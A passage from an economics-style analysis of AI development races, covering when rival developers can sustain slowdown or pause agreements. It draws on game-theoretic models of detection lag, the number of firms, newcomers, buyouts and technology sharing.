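An embedded evaluator of the kind Amodei proposed could shorten the lag by reporting a speed-up before the developer releases anything. Fudenberg and Koh mention METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) as an organization that could do this. If an evaluator cuts the time rivals take to learn of a breach from 0.5 units to 0.1, an agreement that would have failed at a hazard of 0.75 now holds. At a hazard of 0.6, a lag of 0.1 is still slightly too long. Below 0.5, even an instant report doesn't help, because both firms prefer to race.

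The lag may do more harm in reality than in the model. Developers can use unreleased models to speed up their own research, which would make a hidden lead grow faster than $(1-g)L$. Models can also be dangerous before anyone sells access to them. A METR report that Fudenberg and Koh cite deals with the risk from AI agents that developers run internally.

The model's unit of time has no fixed length, so these lags are not forecasts in months. If profits in a mutual race grow 2.7-fold in a year, the unit is a year, and the limits of 0.27 and 0.09 are about 14 and five weeks. But a discount rate of 3 then means that the firms are extremely impatient, valuing a dollar of next year's profit at five cents. At $r = 1.5$, where they value it at 22 cents, the limit at a hazard of 0.75 rises to 0.63, or about 33 weeks. The hazards are also extreme. With a unit of one year, even a 30 percent annual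 chance of losing everything would be too low to make these firms pace. The numbers are less useful than the general lesson that the faster profits grow in a race, the more dangerous the race has to be before the firms restrain themselves.

### When stopping is final

The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can always resume racing, so a mistaken pause only delays them. A firm that disbands its research teams may find it too expensive to start again. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models that case, with two firms that each advance at full speed until they stop for good. A firm that has stopped keeps earning from its existing technology, but it earns less if its rival continues. The danger comes only from developing new technology, so it ends when both firms have stopped. In the pacing model, by contrast, a system above the threshold stays dangerous even when nobody is improving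 it.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop in finite time, as long as the hazard eventually outweighs a firm's gain from going further. With the exponential profit function and a rising hazard, they stop when the hazard reaches $\alpha$, because each knows that the other will see it stop and then have no reason to continue. Together they would earn most by stopping earlier, when the hazard reaches $\alpha - \beta$, since progress by both brings each of them only that much growth. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, they stop at a hazard of 0.5 instead of 0.25, even with perfect observation.

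Next, let news of a stop arrive after a random delay, at rate $\omega$, so that the average delay is $1/\omega$. A firm that stops first falls behind during the delay, while its rival's progress continues to endanger it. If the hazard is constant and greater than $\alpha$, stopping first is worthwhile only if

$$\omega > \frac{r\alpha}{\lambda-\alpha+\beta}.$$

In the paper's example, with $r = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.25$ and $\lambda = 1$, the limit is $1/15$, so racing until disaster is an equilibrium if news takes more than 15 units of time on average. With faster news, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm would still rather stop second, so each waits for the other. When news is fast enough, they overshoot by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

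The delay hides a breach in the pacing model, while in *Racing to Ruin* it hides compliance, so a firm that has stopped can't prove it. An agreement therefore needs evaluators who can confirm that a developer has slowed down as well as raise an alarm when one speeds up.

Finally, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that will never stop, whatever the danger. If firms have too little confidence that their rivals are rational, they race until disaster in every equilibrium. With somewhat more confidence, there is an equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately and another in which they never stop. With high confidence, the chance that two rational firms race forever is small and falls with the square of the odds that a rival is rational. In the example with an average delay of two units, a joint stop becomes possible once each firm thinks there is a 9 percent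 chance that its rival is rational, and the high-confidence range begins at 17 percent. These thresholds are low because a race in this example lasts only one unit of time on average before disaster, so even a small chance of ending it is valuable.

Firms may well have that much confidence in each other. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would call for a pause if all his competitors were sure to join. He answered "I think so," and Amodei agreed. Their statements are not binding, but they are some evidence that these firms are not the type that never stops.

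Faster monitoring can also do harm. Suppose two firms have agreed to stop on a certain date, but neither is sure the other will. Either can keep going until it has confirmation that its rival has stopped. A firm loses less by waiting if that confirmation would arrive quickly, but if both firms wait, neither stops. In the paper's example, firms that put the chance of a rational rival at about 8 percent can stop together if the average monitoring delay is longer than 2.3 units of time. With delays between 2.3 and 0.56 units, every equilibrium is a race to ruin. Below 0.56 units, stopping first is safe enough to be worthwhile, because a rational rival follows almost at once.

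A partial improvement in transparency could therefore be worse than none. This danger is probably smaller for a pacing agreement than for a permanent stop. A firm that can resume racing loses little by being the first to slow down, and the firms can slow down in small steps, as in Schelling's example of instalments.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Both firms in the pacing model know where the safety threshold is and how dangerous it is to exceed it. Restraint can still hold when nobody knows where the danger point is, a case that *Racing to Ruin* can represent with a constant hazard. Disagreement about the hazard is more damaging. Proposition 3 requires pacing to beat racing for each firm, so restraint depends on the less worried one. If one firm believes the hazard is 0.75 and the other believes it is 0.4, the second races, and the first then races too because 0.75 is below the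 upper cutoff. Independent measurements of risk could help an agreement by reducing such disagreement, even if they detected no cheating.

The speed of safety progress is also fixed, whatever the firms do. A developer can't raise $g$ by spending more on safety. If it could, the firms would have another way to make pacing attractive. Slowing down also doesn't deprive safety researchers of better AI tools; pacing would be less effective if it did.

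Everything above assumes that a disaster ruins both the firm that causes it and its rival. A disaster that mostly harmed the public and left its developer in business would barely affect the firms' decisions. A technology can therefore be below the lower cutoff for the firms while being very dangerous to everyone else. In that case, the firms will not restrain themselves unless liability or regulation gives them a reason to.

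Risk can also be private, so that each firm endangers only itself, as in the two-player race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Two players who always develop safely earn 59 each on average. Two who always take the unsafe option earn 68 each, multiplied by the chance of escaping the accumulated risk. Both do better by developing safely once that risk exceeds about 13 percent. A player can avoid private risk by developing safely even if the rival does not, which is impossible when a rival's disaster ruins both.

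A shared fate doesn't always encourage caution, either. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model the timing of deployment and find that firms are more likely to deploy too early as their technologies become more alike. They also find the opposite failure, in which firms hold back to free-ride on what a rival's experiments reveal.

**Profit as the only motive.** Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about losses to society. A firm that minded a disaster twice as much as the loss of its own profits would act roughly as if the hazard were twice as high, which would reduce the lower cutoff in the example from 0.5 to 0.25. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China, but governments may care about who controls the technology, and that motive works against restraint.

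*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two governments that value control as well as survival and have to pay for monitoring. In the baseline example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both show restraint, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond, 1.0 if they race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Because racing is better than waiting while the other advances, the threat to resume development is credible. It would stop being credible if the extra cost and danger of a race outweighed the share of control that a country could win back.

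A 32 percent chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough to deter cheating, because the expected payoff from cheating is then $0.32 \times 1.0 + 0.68 \times 3.2 \approx 2.5$, the same as the payoff from restraint. But a government that miscalculated and cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Making cheating likely to fail would require much stronger monitoring.

In Gan's model, the acceptable lag in detecting a breach shrinks during a pause, because computing power keeps growing and a country that cheats later can move faster. A follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up in secret if it begins cheating at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it begins a year later, and 5.7 months if it begins after two years. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a breach are therefore fast enough at first but too slow a year later. Under Gan's illustrative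 assumptions, the agreement can hold for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, but if the cost doubles, the agreement cannot hold even at the start.

The pacing model assumes that rivals can't copy each other, so a firm that cheats keeps its lead forever. If the rival can copy, the lead shrinks after the breach and the firm gains less from cheating. The same spread of technology that brings newcomers closer to the leaders may therefore make the leaders' promises to each other more credible. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers the extreme case in which every developer publishes its findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and they would all slow down to the pace that is best for them jointly. Real publication is slower and less complete, and it also helps outsiders who haven't joined the agreement.

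Gan's scenario has three developers, each of which adds to the danger, unlike the trailing firm in Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model. Each developer considers only its own share of the harm from going faster. Together they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. A common rule would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. Restraint by one developer achieves much less, because the others slow down only part of the way. These figures come from a scenario and are not estimates, but the incentive to go faster doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

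*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a critical market size above which firms race towards artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. One result from *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms, as long as each sees immediately when another stops. A firm that stops knows that the others will see this and stop in turn, down to the last one, which has no reason to continue alone. The argument fails if even one firm never slows down.

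## Models with more firms: how each addition weakens the agreement

Two leading firms that could hold each other to a slower pace may be unable to do so after a third joins them, even if the third is just as willing to slow down. The usual way to show this is a calculation from the study of price cartels. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) uses it to explain why firms can keep prices high without a formal agreement, because each expects a price war if it undercuts the others. The same calculation applies to a shared slowdown, with a race in place of the price war.

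### How patient the members must be

Suppose that $n$ members together earn a profit of 1 in each period and share it equally. A cheat takes the whole profit once. The others then race, and nobody earns anything afterwards. With a discount factor of $\delta$, keeping the agreement is worth

$$\frac{1}{n}(1+\delta+\delta^2+\dots) = \frac{1}{n(1-\delta)}$$

and cheating is worth 1. The agreement therefore holds if

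$$\delta \ge 1-\frac{1}{n}.$$

Two members need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to keep the agreement, four need 0.75 and ten need 0.9. With each additional member, a cheat can take more from the others and gives up less, because its own share is smaller. Two members can keep the agreement at any interest rate up to 100 percent per period, three at up to 50 percent, and ten at up to 11 percent.

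These assumptions are harsh, because a developer that broke a slowdown would be unlikely to win every customer at once. Suppose a member that cheats captures a fifth of the other members' profit, and the race that follows halves every member's original profit. The agreement then holds only if the discount factor is at least 0.29 with two members, 0.55 with four and 0.78 with ten. These thresholds are lower than under the harsher assumptions, but they still rise with each added member.

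Unequal shares make the agreement harder to keep. A member with a share $s$ of the profit needs a discount factor of at least $1-s$, so a newcomer with a tenth of the profit needs the same discount factor as a member of a group of ten with equal shares, even if it has only two partners. Slow detection also raises the requirement, as it does for two firms. If a firm that cheats collects the whole profit for two periods before the others respond, the required factor rises from 0.75 to 0.87 for four equal members, and from 0.9 to 0.95 for ten.

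Growth makes an agreement easier to keep, because future profits become large compared with what a firm can gain by cheating today. If profits grow by half each period, ten members need a discount factor of only 0.6. But two cautions from Ivaldi and colleagues apply to AI. Growing markets also attract new firms, and collusion is harder in innovative markets, where a firm that expects a breakthrough has less to gain from future cooperation and less to fear from its rivals' retaliation.

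### A newcomer that could arrive at any time

A newcomer that may end the agreement lowers the effective discount factor, as in the two-firm example. If $h$ is the chance per period that one arrives, the agreement holds if

$$\delta(1-h) \ge 1-\frac{1}{n}.$$

With $\delta = 0.9$, the highest chance the members can tolerate falls from 44 percent for two members to 17 percent for four.

| Members | Discount factor needed if no newcomer can arrive | Highest chance of a newcomer per period, at $\delta = 0.9$ |
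|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 44% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 26% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0% |

A newcomer that soon leaves weakens the agreement much less than one that stays. In a version of the model by Ivaldi and colleagues, in each period, with probability $\mu$, an entrant wipes out that period's profit and then leaves. Two firms can then keep their agreement if their discount factor $\delta$ is at least $1/(2-\mu)$. At $\delta = 0.9$, the agreement survives if such entry happens in up to 89 percent of periods. The same calculation for four firms gives 67 percent. A developer whose cheap model takes the leaders' customers until the leaders release their next models would be a newcomer of this kind.

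The number of members an agreement can hold also depends on how long the others take to notice a breach and respond, which is the length of one period in the model. Suppose the yearly discount factor is 0.9 and there is a 50 percent chance each year that a newcomer ends the agreement. If a response takes a year, the effective factor per period is 0.45, too low even for two members. If it takes three months, the factor is 0.82, enough for five members. If it takes one month, the factor is 0.94, enough for fifteen. Faster monitoring can therefore make up for a larger membership or a greater risk of newcomers.

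But the monitoring has to be accurate as well as fast. If members can't tell a breach from an innocent event and respond to both by racing permanently, a false alarm ends the agreement just as a newcomer would. If each member has a 3 percent chance of setting off a false alarm in any period, then at $\delta = 0.9$ the agreement holds with four members but fails with five. Without false alarms, it could hold with ten. As a remedy, Ivaldi and colleagues describe punishing just long enough to deter cheating and then returning to cooperation.

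### A newcomer whose arrival date is known

Knowing exactly when a new member will arrive harms the agreement more than a high chance of arrival does. Suppose the agreement starts with two members, one more joins in each period, and everyone has a discount factor of 0.78. If no one else could join, four members could keep the agreement forever, because they need a discount factor of only 0.75. Five would need 0.8, so everyone knows the agreement will collapse when the fifth arrives.

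1. With four members, this is the last profitable period. A member that keeps its word gets a quarter and then nothing, while a member that cheats alone gets 1. All four cheat.
2. With three members, everyone foresees this, so the next period is worth nothing. A third now is worse than 1 now, and all three cheat.
3. With two members, the next period is again worth nothing, and a half is worse than 1. The agreement fails in its first period.

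An uncertain date prevents this, because no period is known to be the last and keeping the agreement always has some chance of a later reward. If two members have the same discount factor of 0.78 and a newcomer has a one in three chance of arriving each period, their agreement also lasts three periods on average, but their effective discount factor is $0.78 \times 2/3 = 0.52$, just above the 0.5 they need.

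Uncertainty protects the agreement only if there is no date by which it is sure to fail. Suppose members know that the chance of a newcomer will go above their limit for good in the tenth period. The agreement can't hold in that period, so they have no reason to keep it in the ninth, and so on back to the first. The falling cost of training could make the chance of a newcomer rise steadily, but it helps the leaders that nobody knows when it will become too high.

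The backward argument also requires that members would rather cheat in the last period. If racing while the others pace is so dangerous that each firm would rather pace too, no firm cheats in the last period, so the agreement does not unravel.

Ivaldi and colleagues find a similar but milder effect in markets that rise and fall. Predictable downturns hinder collusion more than random ones, because firms at the peak know that any punishment will come when there is little profit left to lose.

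### Races with a single winner

In the models so far, firms earn profits in every period, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a one-time race to build the first powerful AI. Each of $n$ teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and $1-e$ to every other team, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

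If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $es$ to it. The cost is an extra chance $\varepsilon$ of disaster, which matters only if the team wins, and it wins one time in $n$. Gain and cost balance at $s = \mu/(en)$, so the chance of disaster is

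$$1-\frac{\mu}{en}$$

if $\mu$ is less than $en$, and zero otherwise. Additional teams do not increase the reward for cutting corners in this formula. They reduce the cost, because a team that seldom wins is seldom the one whose carelessness leads to disaster.

The next table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$. Setting $e = 1$ means that a firm considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

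| Teams | No team knows any ability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

Enmity matters as much as the number of teams. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk for four uninformed teams from 50 percent to zero. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but they find that it can lower the risk when teams know only their own ability and ability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With $\mu = 6$ and $e = 0.5$, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five.

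In *Racing to the Precipice*, more information makes the race more dangerous, because a team that learns a rival is close behind cuts corners to stay ahead, and since there is only one race, nobody can punish it later. In a repeated game, an agreement needs information to survive, because members can respond to a breach only if they learn of it, and the prospect of their response deters others from cheating. The dangerous information is about how capable a rival is, while the agreement depends on information about whether a rival has kept its word. An embedded evaluator could report breaches without revealing most of what it knows about capabilities, but it could not keep them completely secret. If the agreement limits capabilities, rivals who hear that a developer has reached the limit learn roughly how capable it is. Secrecy is not a safe alternative either, because, as Armstrong and colleagues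 note, it can get in the way of the trust that an agreement requires.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more firms make a race more dangerous, but they start from the firms' budgets. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Beyond the critical market size, firms race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, explained in an article by the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that had dropped out, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

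In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on risk depends on the market. With few firms, more resources can make development safer, since each firm can do more safety work while also moving faster. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which would quickly conflict with antitrust law. In the model, if a single firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer course, its competitors slow down too, which can leave them all better off.

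Both models describe the race that would follow a breach, but neither includes an agreement that members could break. The race becomes more dangerous as firms are added, so members of a large agreement have more reason to fear its collapse. This offsets some of the harm from their smaller shares.

### The advantage of staying outside

A firm that can choose whether to join can also stay out and benefit from the others' restraint. Environmental treaties have this problem because no court can force a country to sign one or to remain in it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, finds that treaties without outside enforcement can do little when many countries share the resource.

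Barrett (1995), in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, works through an example with ten identical countries. If total pollution cuts are $Q$ and country $i$ contributes $q_i$, its net benefit is

$$10Q - \frac{0.25\,q_i^2}{2}.$$

Countries that sign choose the cuts that are best for all signatories together, while each outsider does what is best for itself. Each country earns 3,800 without a treaty and would earn 20,000 if all ten cooperated. The table shows what the next country gets by signing or staying out.

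| Countries that have already signed | Next country stays out | Next country signs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,600 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 6,200 | 5,600 |
| 5 | 11,800 | 8,800 |
| 9 | 32,600 | 20,000 |

A third country is willing to join, but a fourth is not, so the treaty stops at three members and achieves only 12 percent of the possible gain. The advantage of staying out grows as more countries sign, from 600 when three have signed to 12,600 when nine have, so the last few are more tempted to refuse.

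Signatories punish a country that leaves by reducing their own efforts. If one of four members withdraws, the other three cut pollution by 120 each instead of 160. They would not go further, because a harsher punishment would hurt them too. In a large group, one departure harms each remaining member only slightly, so only a small punishment is credible. Barrett finds that many countries sign only when full cooperation would bring little more than no cooperation at all. *A Theory of International Co-operation* shows that the largest group able to sustain full cooperation varies with the problem, from fewer than three countries to at least 200, but a group of 200 can do so only if the gains from cooperation are small.

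This is discouraging for an agreement meant to prevent a catastrophe. The comparison with AI is imperfect, though, and two differences make an AI agreement look less promising while a third makes it look more so. A partial treaty still removes some pollution, while a partial slowdown may achieve nothing if an outsider takes over the frontier. An AI developer that stays out also wins customers from those that slow down, which a polluting country in Barrett's example does not. On the other hand, Barrett's countries gain from every further cut, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model an outsider well behind the frontier adds no danger.

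*On the Difficulty of Collusion* (Cheikbossian and Mahenc, 2018) models a cartel that limits its output while an outsider with lower costs maximizes its own profit. If the cartel has five members with a unit cost of 0.1, the outsider has no costs, and customers would pay at most 1 per unit, the members raise their own profits by 9 percent by holding back together and almost triple the outsider's. A cartel of two or three would earn less by holding back than by competing. If the market for AI works similarly, two leaders who face a capable outsider can't expect a slowdown to raise their profits, and have to value the reduction in danger enough to accept lower ones.

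In the same model, Cheikbossian and Mahenc also find that $n$ firms facing a more efficient outsider can sustain a cartel more easily than $n+1$ identical firms all inside it, because the outsider's presence allows harsher punishments within the cartel. Adding a newcomer widens the agreement's coverage but may also make it less stable.

### Pledges backed by penalties

Penalties can change the choice between signing and staying out. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which two developers choose in every round whether to follow safety precautions, which cost money and time. In the numerical examples of a follow-up, an unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, the race lasts about 100 rounds, and the winner gets 10,000, far more than the 4 that the developers share in each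 round. An unsafe developer loses everything with some probability. The simulated population has 100 developers, who tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

If the risk is below 33 percent, unsafe development spreads and is also better for the developers as a group. Above 78 percent, safe development spreads by itself. Between these limits, safe development would be better for the group, but unsafe development spreads. Copying the other developer's last move, a classic way to sustain cooperation in repeated games, does not help, probably because the final prize is so large that a developer that cheats loses very little by comparison when the other retaliates in later rounds.

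Han and colleagues therefore let a safe developer slow down an unsafe one, though doing so also slows the safe developer. They suggest it could do this by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. Such punishment can make safe development prevail in the middle range. But if it slows the punisher only a little and the unsafe developer a lot, it also suppresses risk-taking below 33 percent, where the group would benefit from taking risks.

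*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up, models developers who can pledge to be safe before they begin. The pledge takes effect only if both sides make it, and only those who then break it face a penalty. A developer that refuses can take risks without penalty, but most developers willing to pledge also take risks when the other side refuses. At low risk, developers who openly refuse the pledge do best. In the lower part of the middle range, those who pledge, keep their word and punish violators do best, and at higher risk developers who are safe without any pledge prevail. The results are similar if an outside institution imposes the penalties. But if punishing a violator slows the punisher just as much, some developers who pledge and then break their word survive.

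Outsiders do so much worse here than in Barrett's example because when one developer refuses the pledge, the other races against it. This is easy to arrange between two developers, but in a group of ten, nine members can't race against one outsider without also racing against each other. Han and colleagues expect their results to carry over to larger groups but leave pledges among many developers to future work. Risk is also private in their model, so a careless rival can hurt a safe developer only by beating it to the prize.

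A larger race can also bring back the problem of small shares. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a similar game to more than two companies, with a prize of 100 for the company furthest ahead at the end, split equally if there is a tie. If all of them develop safely and stay level, each gets 50 in a race of two but only 10 in a race of ten. A company that pulls ahead with a single unsafe step therefore gains an extra 90 in the race of ten, compared with 50 in the race of two, before counting the risk.

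### A third firm that never slows down

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model has only two firms, so the effect of a third is inferred here from their assumptions and not proved in their paper. Suppose two leaders pace along the safety threshold while a third firm starts behind them and always races. Like any trailing firm in the model, it adds no risk until it passes the threshold. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed and the third firm starts 0.5 units behind, it reaches the threshold after one unit of time.

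From then on, the third firm determines the hazard, so a leader that holds back gives up profit without making anyone safer. Both leaders therefore race as well, however high the hazard is. With only two firms, a high enough hazard kept both of them pacing.

Whether the leaders pace until the third firm arrives depends on the hazard. In the earlier numerical example, a hazard above 1 made pacing attractive even to a firm that expected its rival to race, so the leaders would stay at the threshold as long as doing so kept them safe. With a hazard between 0.5 and 1, each leader paces only because a breach would start a race. If a race will start anyway on a known date, that threat doesn't deter a breach just before the date, and therefore doesn't deter one at any earlier moment, as in the case of the fifth member. The third firm could therefore destroy the agreement long before it caught up,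 in the range where two firms most need a promise. An uncertain arrival date would again give the leaders some protection. A third firm that could only copy would never pass the leaders and would leave the hazard unchanged.

*Racing to Ruin* showed that doubt about a single rival can be enough to keep two firms racing. That doubt grows with each additional rival. Suppose each developer has a 90 percent chance, independently of the others, of being willing to stop when everyone else does. A firm with one rival can then be 90 percent confident that its rival is willing to stop. With three rivals, it can be only 73 percent confident that all of them are willing, and with nine, only 39 percent.

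## Models of newcomers: buying them out, sharing with them or fighting them

To protect their agreement, leaders can try to buy a newcomer, give it technology in return for staying out of the race, or make its business so unprofitable that it stays away. Economists have modelled all three responses, but mostly for ordinary markets where incumbents want to protect their profits rather than prevent a disaster. Any of these responses might also be illegal.

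### Buying a newcomer

Suppose three leaders each expect future profits worth 10 today. A newcomer would earn profits worth 4 and cut each leader's to 7. Buying the newcomer and closing it would save the leaders 9 in total, before the purchase price, and its owners would accept anything above 4. If the two sides split the difference of 5 evenly, the price is 6.5.

No leader would buy out the newcomer alone, because that leader would gain only 3 and pay at least 4. The other two would gain 3 each and pay nothing. The leaders therefore have to buy it out together, and each will want the others to pay most of the price.

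The prospect of a sale also attracts newcomers. *Entry for Buyout* (Rasmusen, 1988) shows that a firm may enter a market where it could never make money by competing, because an incumbent will pay to buy it out. In the example with three leaders, a newcomer with an entry cost of 5 would lose 1 by competing but make 1.5 by selling.

A textbook chapter, Rasmusen's *Entry* (1999), works through a case with a single incumbent. A newcomer spends 300 on capacity and would earn 299 by competing, so it would stay out unless it could sell itself to the incumbent. The two firms would earn a total of 598 if they competed, but the incumbent could earn 1,424 if it owned both. The incumbent pays the newcomer 712, which is the 299 it would have earned by competing plus 413, half of the gain from combining the firms. The incumbent makes a profit of 999 if nobody can enter, but only 412 if it has to buy the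 newcomer.

The incumbent might hope to lower the price by threatening fierce competition. Let $M$ be what the buyers earn after the purchase, and let $R_b$ and $R_e$ be what the buyers and the entrant would earn by competing. An even split then gives a price of

$$B = R_e + \frac{M-R_b-R_e}{2} = \frac{M+R_e-R_b}{2}.$$

A price war that costs the newcomer as much as it costs the leaders combined doesn't change $B$. If it takes 3 from the newcomer and 1 from each of the three leaders, the buyout price is still 6.5. The buyout gets cheaper only if the war costs the newcomer more than it costs the leaders combined, which is unlikely if the leaders have most of the customers.

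After a purchase, the market is as attractive to the next newcomer as it was to the first. If entry costs 3 and the leaders pay 6.5 for each newcomer, each one makes 3.5 by entering and selling, and four purchases use up 26 of the leaders' 30. But leaders who foresaw this would not buy the first one. Suppose a second newcomer is waiting, and the market has room for only one newcomer. If the leaders buy the first, they will have to pay 6.5 for the second, which leaves them 23.5 before subtracting the price of the first. If they let the first one stay, they keep 21. Buying it therefore gains them only 2.5, less than the 4 its owners want.

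A newcomer with an entry cost of 5 would then stay out, because it could no longer count on being bought out. Rasmusen likewise concludes that with many potential entrants, the incumbent will pay little for any one of them, and nobody wants to enter first. Having several incumbents can also discourage newcomers from entering just to be bought out. The leaders' quarrel over who should pay may therefore protect them a little.

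If newcomers arrive over many years, a purchase at least gains time. At a discount factor of 0.9, the leaders' total loss of 9 is a loss of 0.9 per period. If the chance of another newcomer is $h$ per period, and the leaders gain nothing from later purchases, buying the present one is worthwhile only if

$$\frac{0.9}{1-0.9(1-h)} \ge 4,$$

which means that $h$ can be at most about 14 percent.

Buying several newcomers at once is harder still. Kamien and Zang (1990), in *The Limits of Monopolization Through Acquisition*, find that firms can monopolize an industry by buying their rivals only if it has relatively few firms, because an owner who refuses to sell benefits when the others sell. In a market where the price falls steadily with output and production costs nothing, a lone firm earns 36 in arbitrary units, two competing firms earn 16 each and three earn 9 each. If one of the three tries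 to buy the other two, each owner will demand 16, since it would earn that much by refusing while the other sold. The buyer would pay 32 and keep 4, less than the 9 it already earns. The deal fails even though it would raise total profit from 27 to 36.

**The danger of disaster.** Leaders will pay more if the newcomer is dangerous. Suppose its entry brings a chance $p$ of a disaster that wipes out everyone's profit. The leaders then expect $21(1-p)$ if they don't buy, and the newcomer expects $4(1-p)$. The even-split price becomes

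$$B = 6.5 + 8.5p,$$

or 7.35 at a 10 percent risk and 9.05 at 30 percent. Once the risk exceeds 1 in 11, even a single leader gains by buying alone. At 10 percent, for instance, the purchase is worth 3.7 to it, and the owners would accept anything above 3.6. Each leader would still prefer that another one paid.

Buyouts give a reckless newcomer a better price than a careful one. If leaders were known to buy dangerous companies, founders would have a reason to look dangerous or even be dangerous. A purchase also doesn't remove the know-how. Researchers can leave and start another company, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model keeps it.

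### Sharing technology with a newcomer

Leaders could also pay a newcomer to hold back while it remains independent. If they pay everything at once, it can take the money and race anyway, but if they pay in instalments, it may doubt the payments will continue. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, proposes offering technology instead, much as nuclear powers offered civilian know-how to countries that renounced nuclear weapons.

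Their model has two states, a leader and a laggard. In each period, both decide whether to do research, which lowers a state's payoff by 1. Research may produce a discovery, and any discovery may be transformative AI, which ends the race with a lasting gain for the winner and a lasting loss for the other state. Research may also cause an accident that harms both. A state gets the full benefit of a discovery unless the other state has it too, in which case they split the benefit.

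Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on.

The laggard will accept a deal if it is far enough behind to have little chance of winning. The leader will accept one if the laggard is close enough to threaten it, or if the laggard's accidents would be harmful enough. When discoveries short of transformative AI bring little benefit, a distant laggard gives up even without a deal. When they bring more, the laggard keeps racing however far behind it is, and a deal may be possible only when it is neither too close nor too far behind. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

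In one of their examples, a period of research yields a discovery 40 percent of the time, and one discovery in ten is transformative. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period, accidents reduce each state's expected payoff by 0.25 for every period in which either one does research, and the discount factor is 0.95. Winning the race adds 1 per period to a state's payoff and losing it subtracts 4. The deal holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the laggard would rather race, and if it is three or more, the leader would.

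When the gap is large, the leader gains by breaking the deal. By withholding one discovery, it keeps an extra 0.45 per period forever, worth 8.55 today. In the race that follows, the laggard's own discoveries reduce the leader's payoff by about as much as continued sharing would have. The leader's only other expected losses come from the laggard's accidents, which take away at most 4.75 in today's terms, and from the chance of losing the race, which is tiny if the laggard is far behind. At a gap of two, that chance is large enough to keep the leader to the deal.

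High stakes therefore help keep the deal, because they make the leader willing to share. If the loser of the race loses 1 per period instead of 4, the leader breaks the deal at every gap. The result is odd because high stakes usually make a race harder to avoid.

Payment in money can fail where sharing works, because the gap between leader and laggard grows as the leader advances. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to resume the race, and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will race while it still has a chance. The leader foresees that too, so the deal unravels from the end back to the start, as an agreement can when everyone knows its last period. Stafford and Trager find that this happens when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far off, since the laggard can then predict when the payments will end. In other cases, payment works and sharing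 doesn't. A buyout avoids the problem because the laggard's owners give up control when they take the money.

A deal in which the leader shares its older discoveries and the laggard stops its own research can survive without good monitoring. A laggard that cheats has to pay for research when it could have had the older discoveries for free, and it risks an accident that would expose it. Cheating often isn't worth it if transformative AI is a long way off. If the laggard can't see what the leader discovers, the leader can hand over one discovery at a time on fixed dates. This arrangement may collapse through bad luck, because the laggard can't tell whether a leader that misses a date is cheating or has just discovered nothing for a while.

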